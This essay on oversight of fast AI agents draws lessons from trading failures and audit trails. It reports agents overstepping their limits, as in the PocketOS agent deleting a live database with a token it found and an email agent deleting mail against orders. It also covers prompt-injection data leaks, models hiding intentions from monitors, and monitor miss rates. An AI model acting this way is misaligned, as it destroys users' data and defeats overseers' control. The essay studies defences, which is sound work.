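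PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had no such limit on April 24, 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed to match. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command. The volume turned out to hold the live customer database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

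The token was meant for managing web domains, but it could also delete data. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the choice was not obvious to someone creating a token. On either account, a token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to react within nine seconds.

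The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He also published the agent's apology, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model wrote it afterward in answer to a question.

Crane wrote that the volume's backups had disappeared with it and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. For more than a day, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, which included backups at another site. If PocketOS had practiced restoring its database, it would probably have discovered that it had no recent backup of its own.

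Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same command sent by a program took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported losing a volume through the same command on April 13. An employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made on the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to deletions made by programs. Abdelwahab summed up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

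### An email agent that would not stop

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had trouble stopping an agent while she watched it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts from February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. When it started deleting emails anyway, she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

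According to Yue, her inbox was too large to fit in the agent's working memory. The agent compressed the earlier part of the session to make room and lost her instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to cause the problem.

It is uncertain how many emails the agent deleted, if any. Windows Central reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. A conference speaker quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The explanation of the cause comes from Yue, and nobody else seems to have checked it. Crane's account also comes from the user, but Railway confirmed the token, the command and the immediate deletion.

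If Yue's explanation is right, a mail account that let the agent read but not delete email would have protected her, because compressing the session would not have changed the agent's permissions. Her stop commands could also fail because they reached the agent as messages, and an agent that has lost or disregarded one instruction may disregard the next. A kill switch should therefore work without the agent's cooperation, for example by ending its processes or withdrawing its access to the mailbox. The person who needs it must also be able to reach it, which for Yue meant from her phone.

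### Separating what can be undone

Blocking every risky action would leave agents of little use, so many designs let them take reversible actions freely and add a check before irreversible ones. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, saves the state of a system before any destructive action. Restoring that state cannot take back a sent email, so its rules call for human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *MemTX* (2026) puts an automatic check before irreversible actions. For example, an agent cannot issue a refund while its conclusion that the customer qualifies is still marked as tentative.

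Deciding what counts as reversible is difficult. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a full restoration: someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person or program that acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The PocketOS deletion fails at least the second condition because Crane needed Railway's help to recover the data. A day earlier, he might reasonably have classed the deletion as reversible because he believed he had backups.

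Restoring an old copy can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file erased work that someone else had added since it was saved. The company in the database example would likewise lose the day's genuine orders if it restored last night's backup.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from read-only tools to tools whose effects can't be undone. They put 115 of the 203 tools that can change something in the most severe class. But when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had suggested, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were more severe than the originals. The ratings differed partly in whether they counted everyone who might see a change. A company would have to settle such questions before relying on the classes.

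Sorting actions this way may not reduce the number of approvals much either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of agents at work. In the 1,209 harmless sessions, the rules would have produced 1,904 requests for a person's approval. Simply requiring approval for everything except reading would have produced 1,895. At about one and a half requests a session, approval fatigue would remain a problem.

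### Harm made of permitted steps

Critics object that a limit stops only the harms somebody foresaw, and Knight's history supports them. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop after a trade and added an item to a checklist. The SEC concluded that the firm had guarded only against a repeat of the same accident. Ten months later, a different accident cost Knight about 60 times as much.

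But a cap on Knight's total exposure would have stopped Power Peg even though no one had foreseen it. The basket limit that Citigroup lacked would likewise have blocked the order, whether it came from a typing mistake, a software fault or a thief. The objection, though strong against limits aimed at particular causes, is therefore much weaker against limits on total consequences. Limits of this second kind need something to count, such as dollars, deleted records or sent emails. An agent that gives customers bad medical advice may send no more messages than one that gives good advice, so a cap on messages might not stop it.

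A fixed limit can even catch drift if somebody measures the right quantity. If the insurance company had decided at the start to stop its system when the error rate reached 2 percent, it would have stopped it after ten months, but its monthly comparisons never triggered an alarm. The company would still have had to keep rechecking a sample of claims to know the error rate.

Critics also point out that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that its limits allow. For instance, it may be allowed to read a customer file and to open web pages. If an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, the agent might open a web address that contains the customer's details, which sends them to whoever runs the site. A rule applied to one action at a time would allow both steps because it would classify each as reading.

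Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks earlier events in a session. Once an agent has read data, the guard requires approval for any action that could send data to a destination not on an approved list. In 29 recorded sessions where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, the guard would have required approval every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule about reading. It added only nine approval requests across the 1,209 harmless sessions. All 11 additional catches came from treating web pages as a possible leak, so they show that the guard closes one known gap, not that it can recognize harmful sequences in general. The recordings also all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an agent in a recording cannot look for a way around a block, as the PocketOS agent did when its login failed and it searched for another token.

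In the test, the guard's memory also reset with each session. An agent could read a customer list on Monday, save a summary, and email it in a new session on Thursday without needing approval. Keeping the memory for a month would prevent this, but almost every agent would read something private in that time, so nearly every message to a new address would need approval.

Some harmful sequences of actions involve nothing that a rule could easily count. A coding agent might add a test account on Monday, open a network connection on Wednesday and turn off a noisy log on Friday. A programmer could have a good reason for each change, but together they might let an intruder into the system unnoticed. To catch this, a person or another AI model has to judge the whole sequence.

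## Having AI monitors watch and stop agents in real time

An agent that makes 20 changes a second adds 72,000 lines to its log in an hour. An engineer who spent two seconds on each line would need a 40-hour week to read them. An AI monitor can keep up with the agent because a company can run as many copies of the monitor as it is willing to pay for.

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that human reviewers can at best explain a machine-speed failure after the damage is done. He concludes that AI has to monitor AI, while people set the rules, decide when the monitor must alert them, and remain accountable for the results. Kazim runs a company that sells AI governance tools, so he has a stake in this conclusion. His argument also doesn't show that fast oversight requires AI, since Citigroup's hard blocks rejected $248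 billion of orders at machine speed without it. AI monitors are useful where no simple rule can separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

Even investigators working after an incident now need AI to read the record. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which agents left about 1,300 transcripts.

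### Checking before an action or after it

A monitor can approve each action before the agent takes it, or it can let the agent continue and read the log a little later. Approving every action first slows the agent down, but a monitor that recognized the first bad change would prevent all of the damage. If each check took 600 milliseconds, the database agent's 83-minute job of changing 100,000 records would take 18 hours. With 32-millisecond checks, it would take about two and a quarter hours.

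A monitor that reads the log later doesn't slow the agent down, but the harm continues in the meantime. A monitor that runs one minute behind and can stop the agent by itself would let through 1,200 bad changes. It would do no better than the engineer on duty if it ran five minutes behind.

Checking actions after a delay makes faults easier to recognize. One overwritten phone number looks like an ordinary correction, but a few hundred in a row look like a fault. The delay also allows the monitor to use a larger, slower model. A company can combine the two methods by holding only the actions that could do lasting harm until a monitor has checked them, and reviewing the rest afterward.

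### Trajectory Guard

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried to make the wait before each action as short as possible. Advani's detector is a small neural network that takes a task and the agent's list of steps and judges whether the list looks wrong. It first turns the task and each step into numbers that represent their meaning. One part then condenses the task into 128 numbers, and another reads the steps in order and condenses them into 128 more.

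Advani trained the network on 5,752 good records with two goals. The first was to place each list of steps close to its own task and far from other tasks, so that steps belonging to some other job would stand out. The second was to reconstruct the original steps from their condensed form. A network that has practiced only on sensible sequences reconstructs a garbled one badly, and the size of the error gives the garbling away. Training minimized a weighted sum:

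total error = task mismatch + 0.5 × reconstruction error

Advani measured the result with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On records from customer service in fields such as banking and telecoms, Trajectory Guard had a precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) of 0.90 and a recall (the share of real problems it caught) of 0.86. Its F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. On a second set it scored 0.94. On practice data, it scored 0.92 when trained for both of its two training goals, and 0.82 or 0.75 when trained for only one. Simpler methods that averaged all the steps together scored no higher than 0.69, because averaging hides a single bad step.

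Trajectory Guard is a small model whose advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per record on a graphics processor, while three language models that Advani used as judges over the internet took 557 to 735 milliseconds. The best judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95 on the two sets combined, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

The test was fairly easy, though. Advani made the bad records by having GPT-5 add one to three wrong steps to good ones. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone plan then searches for new applications to download. That step is unrelated to the task, so it is easier to spot than the database agent's bad changes, which would look almost exactly like its normal work. Adding steps also makes a record longer, a clue that may be absent in a real failure.

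Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and also tested the detector on two outside collections of failures. It caught 86 percent of 3,802 records from a security benchmark and 92 percent of 184 failure logs from teams of agents. Neither collection contained good records, so these tests could not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100 percent.

### TrajAD

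An alarm is more useful if it also identifies where the trouble began. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model to read an agent's trajectory at regular intervals and report whether it is normal and, if not, which step went wrong first. If step 7 is faulty, the system halts the agent, restores the state after step 6 and lets the agent try again. The agent doesn't have to restart the whole task, but this works only for reversible steps. If the monitor checks every five steps, the agent can also take up to four more steps after an error before the next check.

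Liu and colleagues made each faulty record by altering one step in a good one. For example, they replaced sound reasoning with a mistake, added a pointless loop, or had the agent ignore an inserted message that the task was complete. A language model then wrote the remaining steps as if the agent had carried on from the error. This is more realistic than adding unrelated steps, because real mistakes affect later steps.

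Half of the test records were faulty. TrajAD scored 82 percent on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty records, while the same language model without the special training scored 70 percent. The training helped much more with finding the faulty step, raising the score from 6 percent to 54 percent. Liu and colleagues also trained the detector without any records of tasks in simulated physical settings and then tested it on those records. It still detected errors well but found the exact step only 38 percent of the time. A system that relied on these answers would often restart from the wrong place, either discarding good work or leaving the error in.

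People who checked 500 of the records agreed with about 95 percent of the labels. Their agreement is good evidence that the planted errors are where the researchers say they are, but it isn't good evidence that agents make such errors on their own. The finished records also show what happened after each mistake, but a monitor watching a live agent has to decide before most of the consequences appear.

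### Monitors that companies already use

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain files but cannot freely reach the internet. Codex used to ask the user for approval whenever it needed to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement in which a second AI agent reviews the request and approves or denies it before the action runs.

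In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox, where no review was necessary. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. The figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

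In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and 99.3 percent of those caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. According to OpenAI's documentation (*Auto-review*), the system interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews, so that the agent cannot keep rephrasing a request until it is approved. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is no defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

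Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them within a project need no check, since users can review and reverse those edits. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether to allow them and errs toward blocking. If the filter flags one, the same model reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning. This second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10 percent or 30 percent.

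OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much the monitor should read. OpenAI's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes everything except the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the verdict. Anthropic reports that including the rest made the monitor worse at catching overreach. In one incident in Anthropic's log, which resembles the PocketOS deletion, an agent began searching files for other access tokens after a login error. Anthropic lists this among the actions auto mode should block.

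A monitor that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions may still be better than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which is strong evidence of approval fatigue. They may have been less careful than a programmer at work because they had no code of their own to lose. But real users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests, so the difference may not be large.

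Other tests have produced very different numbers. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment that put things the agent was allowed to touch next to similar things that it was not. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81 percent. Anthropic's testers had faced an obviously dangerous command, whereas judging the actions in this experiment depended on exactly what the user had permitted. Buyers can learn very little from a monitor's catch rate unless they know how it was tested.

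Both companies also examine activity after it happens. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers, starting with probes of a model's internal signals, followed by an AI reviewer, automated investigations and finally a human response. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that works with these monitors and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. In 35 seconds, the database agent would make another 700 changes. If Control Room fails, it stops the models, which is the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge wanted.

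Anthropic monitors some kinds of agent activity much more fully than others. According to figures from its August risk report, reproduced by ai.rud.is (2026), one monitor reads all the output of common internal agents when they use extended reasoning, while another samples a quarter of the consequential actions by coding agents and only 0.02 percent of miscellaneous traffic. Further filters reduce the alarms to about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, points out that such filters can discard a real attack that the first monitor caught. Anthropic has published how often monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a person. GovAI knew of no other developers that had published anything about such monitoring.

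### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Companies need these filters because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Then:

false alarms per true alarm = (0.9999 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.95) ≈ 105

If a company's agents took a million actions a day and 100 were harmful, a monitor that flagged 95 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Checking them all at two minutes each would keep 42 people busy for eight hours. If those people missed 30 percent of the real ones, as radiologists did with similarly rare cancers in a study by Evans and colleagues, the company would catch about 67 of the 100 harmful actions rather than 95.

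An F1 score from a test in which half the records are bad does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise when bad records are rare. Trajectory Guard's published results imply that it wrongly flags about 5 percent of good records. If only one record in 10,000 were bad, it would raise more than 500 false alarms for each true one, and its F1 would fall from 0.92 to less than 0.004 even though the detector had not changed.

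Monitoring fewer actions greatly reduces false alarms. In OpenAI's illustration, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. If the one harmful action were among those 720, the monitor in the example would raise about eight false alarms for each true one, instead of 105. This works only if the sandbox is safe enough that nothing inside it needs checking.

Checking flagged actions a second time also reduces false alarms. At Anthropic's published rates, the fast filter alone would raise about 900 false alarms for each true one, and the two stages together would raise about 48. Even 48 may be tolerable for a monitor that blocks single actions, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task and nobody has to investigate. It would be far too many if each alarm stopped a day's work or woke an engineer.

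### When the monitor makes the agent's mistake

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Critics worry that such a monitor will have the same blind spots as the agent it watches. A model that considers an action reasonable when it is the agent may also consider it reasonable when it is the monitor, and hidden instructions that hijack one may hijack the other.

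Anthropic's results fit this worry. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The agent had apparently made much the same mistake, and both were Claude models. Their shared origin may not be the cause, since a model from another company might have misread the user too.

The usual reply is to use several independent detectors. If two detectors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent. If they always fail on the same cases, the second catches nothing that the first missed. Because an alarm from either one would count, the company would also have to deal with up to twice as many false alarms.

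Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers gives a rough idea of how independent two very different reviewers are. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of these if their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, but they refused only six. Apparently, the commands that the AI missed were also harder for people to catch. Two AI models' mistakes would probably overlap even more, so multiplying their miss rates would underestimate how often both miss the same command.

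Detectors are less likely to fail together if they examine different things. A model might keep its plan out of its written reasoning but still take an action that a command checker blocks, or it might take harmless-looking steps while its reasoning reveals the plan. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that examine the model's internals rather than its commands or written reasoning. They look for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a good score by cheating on the task. Such a probe can run in real time, and a persuasive excuse would not necessarily change the signal.

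A second detector that examines only what the first has flagged, as in auto mode, can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the first missed. To catch more harmful actions, each detector must watch the agent directly and be able to raise an alarm by itself. One of them can be a simple limit like those brokers use. A cap of 1,000 changed records an hour would halt the database agent after 50 seconds, even if every AI monitor classified the changes as routine corrections.

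## Recording everything and examining it afterwards

A cap that halts the database agent after 50 seconds leaves the company with 1,000 changed records and no explanation. If the company has kept a full log of the agent's work, an engineer can spend an afternoon reviewing what the agent did in a minute, find the first bad change, and restore each old value. People who favor this approach accept that nobody can watch a fast agent live, but they argue that a good log still lets people repair damage, hold somebody responsible and fix the cause. People can also search old logs for trouble that nobody suspected at the time. Anthropic, for example, has gone back through 141,006 runs.

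The SEC could trace Knight's losses to a single server because computers had logged the trades. Fines like those on Knight and Citigroup don't deter a trading program or an AI agent, but they give the company that runs one a reason to be careful.

Securities regulators have taken this approach further than almost anyone, largely because of what they could not see in 2010.

### What regulators could see in 2010

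Regulators' staff published their full account of the flash crash on September 30, 2010, nearly five months after it happened. The futures data came from one exchange, but stocks traded on many exchanges and private venues, and no single record covered them all.

FINRA, which supervises brokers, kept the main record of stock orders. In a comment letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) recalls that only its member brokers reported to this system. The system did not receive orders and trades directly from the exchanges, and it did not cover options. FINRA had to get each exchange's data separately, convert it to a common format and match it with its own. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), this work was slow and prone to error, partly because the same order might have no common identifier in two sources.

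Data on completed trades was easier to get. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) describes how, within two weeks, the regulators had analyzed trades in 19 billion shares and the best prices for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day. Euromoney found the resulting 151 pages "not very illuminating". The best price on an exchange doesn't show how many other orders are waiting behind it, and the disappearance of those orders was a large part of the problem.

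Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the reconstruction took months largely because the SEC lacked the tools and data. This is probably right, but better data would not have removed all the delay, because staff also interviewed trading firms about why they had stopped buying, which order records don't show.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was fully working in July 2024, 14 years after the 2010 flash crash.

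The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers US stocks and options. It records when a broker receives or creates an order, every place the order goes, and every change, cancellation and trade. Each firm gives the order a different number, and CAT links these numbers. If a customer's order passes through two brokers and is split between three exchanges, an investigator can follow every piece. A coded customer number also connects one customer's trading at different brokers without revealing the customer's name.

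The Consolidated Audit Trail doesn't cover futures, so it would not contain the E-mini orders that the 2010 flash crash began with. Investigators would still have to combine it with data from CME.

Its timing has limits too. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The tolerance would be one second for events that people enter by hand. Two brokers could obey the rule with clocks 100 milliseconds apart. Their records could not then show which of them acted first in a race won by 100 microseconds, although an exchange's own record of arrivals could.

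CAT is much too slow to stop anything. Firms must report Monday's orders by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Firms then correct their errors, and the final linked version is due on the sixth day after the trade.

CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. Reading them at two seconds each, as the engineer did with the agent's log, would require a staff of about 42 million. The SEC expected in 2016 that CAT would cost about $56 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was $248 million, and cuts brought the 2026 budget down to $156 million. At the 2024 volume, the 2026 budget comes to roughly a dollar per million events, not counting what brokers spend on their own reporting.

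The argument over who should pay has gone to court twice. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the cost but left the system intact, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains. The SEC approved a revised method in March 2026 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that method as well. SIFMA, a larger trade group, supported them in May, objecting in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) that brokers would have to pay large and poorly controlled fees.

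The SEC's November proposal would avoid this dispute by putting CAT under the SEC's control and asking Congress to fund it. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that firms would keep submitting much the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and CAT keeps running in the meantime.

### Price swings too short to see

Stored data can reveal events that nobody noticed. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched five years of US stock prices, from January 2006 to February 2011, for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent in total, all within 1.5 seconds.

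They found 18,520 such events, or about 14 per trading day. In one of them, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26 percent in 25 milliseconds. The average volunteer took about nine times as long to press a button, so somebody watching the price would have seen at most a flicker.

Johnson and colleagues also found that events shorter than about a second were more common than the frequency of longer events would suggest, and that their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. They concluded that at these speeds, where people are too slow to take part, markets enter a different state in which trading programs crowd into the same strategies and react to one another.

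The events are real, but later work casts doubt on this explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) had already attributed most small flash crashes to a type of order that trades against whatever orders are available on several exchanges at once. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single large order caused most of the price change in at least 60 percent of the events they studied, which can happen without many machines interacting. The dispute is hard to settle with price data alone, because prices don't show who was trading.

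### How surveillance looks for spoofing

Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares for less than the current price of $10.00. The trader offers 50,000 shares for sale at $10.03. Others see a large seller, expect the price to fall and lower their own offers to $9.98. The trader buys 1,000 shares from them and cancels the large order. Spreading the false orders over several prices is called layering.

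A list of completed trades would show only that someone bought 1,000 shares at $9.98, and would leave out the evidence of spoofing, which is the order that never traded. The SEC notes that its older system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades, so investigators use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to look for spoofing.

The software searches for a large order on one side of the market, followed by a small purchase or sale on the other and then a quick cancellation of the large order. A careful spoofer might place the false order through one broker and the real one through another, on a different exchange. Neither broker would see anything odd, but the coded customer number in CAT links the two orders. The link sometimes fails for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and end up with several numbers.

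Canceling an order is legal, and honest high-frequency traders cancel most of theirs as prices change, so a single cancellation proves little. Investigators look for a trader who cancels orders hundreds of times and almost always profits from trades on the opposite side of the market. They then look for messages or program settings that show the trader's intent.

FINRA says CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud and manipulation. Linked records plausibly help, but FINRA is not neutral, since one of its subsidiaries runs the system.

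### The case of Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. US authorities charged him in April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash. They said that on the day of the crash he used a program that kept large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them with it, so that they rarely traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders on the exchange. The program changed them more than 19,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

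The plea established that he had spoofed, but not that he had caused the crash. The government said his orders had contributed to it. His program withdrew them at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the government's claim with a much more detailed record than earlier researchers had used. They rebuilt the list of waiting E-mini orders, ten price levels deep on each side, for every millisecond. The record showed a growing surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, as the charges against Sarao implied, but only at prices far from the current one. They then used data from several days to test whether a surplus that far away predicts where the price goes next. They found almost no effect and concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. They favored the explanation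 that regulators' staff gave in 2010.

Experts working for the government had concluded that such distant orders do move prices. Aldrich and colleagues' evidence on the size of the effect seems stronger, but they admit that it isn't conclusive. If some trading programs tracked distant orders and stopped buying because of them, nobody could tell from the record, because people outside the firms could not inspect the programs. Researchers also can't rerun May 6 without Sarao's orders to measure the difference.

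In the same paper, Aldrich and colleagues question whether CME's five-second pause ended the fall, as is usually believed. Reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the public data feed began labeling the reports as late, and the recovery followed at once. Some traders may have stopped buying because they distrusted the data and returned when they could tell which prices were old. The researchers call this idea "preliminary and tenuous". Because the labels appeared shortly after the pause, even a record accurate to the millisecond leaves at least two explanations for the recovery.

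### What an agent's record must contain

A trajectory is to an agent roughly what CAT's chain of events is to an order. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* names the basic contents in its title: what the model did, which tools it used, and the instructions that led from one step to the next. The market cases and the agent incidents of 2026 suggest some further requirements:

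- **Failed and blocked attempts.** These are the equivalent of canceled orders. A log of completed actions at PocketOS would have shown one deletion, but not the failed login or the search for another token that came before it.
- **What the agent could see at each step.** A log of commands alone could not confirm that Summer Yue's email agent had lost her instruction.
- **Links between agents.** When one agent starts ten others, each needs a number that leads back to the first, or nobody will be able to connect their actions.
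- **The state before each change.** The company can restore a phone number only if the record includes the old one.
- **The exact version of the model, its settings and its permissions.** A supplier may update a model without its customers noticing, and then nobody can tell whether the model or its work has changed.

The company should also store the record where the agent can't alter it, because an agent with permission to delete a database may be able to delete the log of the deletion.

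If investigators have saved everything on this list and the model is still available, they can rerun the agent from the moment before a mistake, which is a large advantage over investigators of markets. For example, if they suspect that an instruction hidden in a web page made an agent leak a file, they can run that step 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. If the agent leaks the file 60 times with the instruction and never without it, they have much better evidence of the cause than anyone has for the flash crash.

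Such tests are imperfect because the agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and because investigators can't easily recreate the outside people and systems it was dealing with.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after release. Companies that sell or use such a system must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The seller must also have a plan for collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance throughout its time in service.

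Sellers must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. These deadlines suit sudden failures better than drift, because the time doesn't start running until somebody is aware of the incident.

The EU has amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, so a system that drifts without being redesigned could stay outside the rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had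 a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

Neither of the running examples would clearly count as high-risk. The Act lists AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that sorts claims, and an agent that tidies a customer database is probably outside the Act altogether. The companies would have to keep good records voluntarily.

Six months of logs may also not be enough to detect slow drift. The insurance system's error rate rose by 0.6 percentage points in six months, just above the half-point rise that triggers an investigation. If it had risen half as fast, the company could have deleted the early records before the difference was large enough to notice. Recording each month's error rate helps, but the team would need the original claims to check whether its reviewers' standards had also changed. Keeping a few hundred claims from the first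 month would make that check possible and take little storage.

### When a record is not enough

A record can't reverse lasting harm, so this approach works best when people can recover from the first failure and learn from it before a second. It offers little protection against a failure so large that people may be unable to recover.

Detailed records are also dangerous to keep. An agent's trajectory may contain every customer file and private message it has read, all in one place. Critics of CAT raised the same concern about investors' personal details, and the head of the American Securities Association called the system a "honeypot" for hackers. By early 2026, the SEC had removed names, addresses and birth years from CAT. Investigators must now ask brokers to identify the person behind a coded number, which takes longer. Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies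 calls to strip CAT* that the association has since cited a leak of the SEC's own case files as evidence that the risk continues.

Storage is a smaller problem for most companies. At CAT's price per event, an hour of the database agent's work would cost about seven cents to record. Trajectories take up more room than stock orders because they include long documents, but companies can keep the documents for a shorter time. Deleting data too early can destroy evidence, though. The SEC now allows CAT to delete data after three years to save money, but the charges against Sarao came after almost five years. Under a similar rule, the evidence would have survived only if an investigator had already copied it.

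The work of reading the records is harder to avoid. Knight's staff overlooked 97 warning emails. On the day of the crash, according to the criminal complaint against Sarao, CME wrote to remind the firm that handled his trades that traders must enter orders in good faith. Sarao told his broker that he had called the exchange and told them to "kiss my ass", and he went on trading for years.

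## Testing for slow change, and how long detection must take

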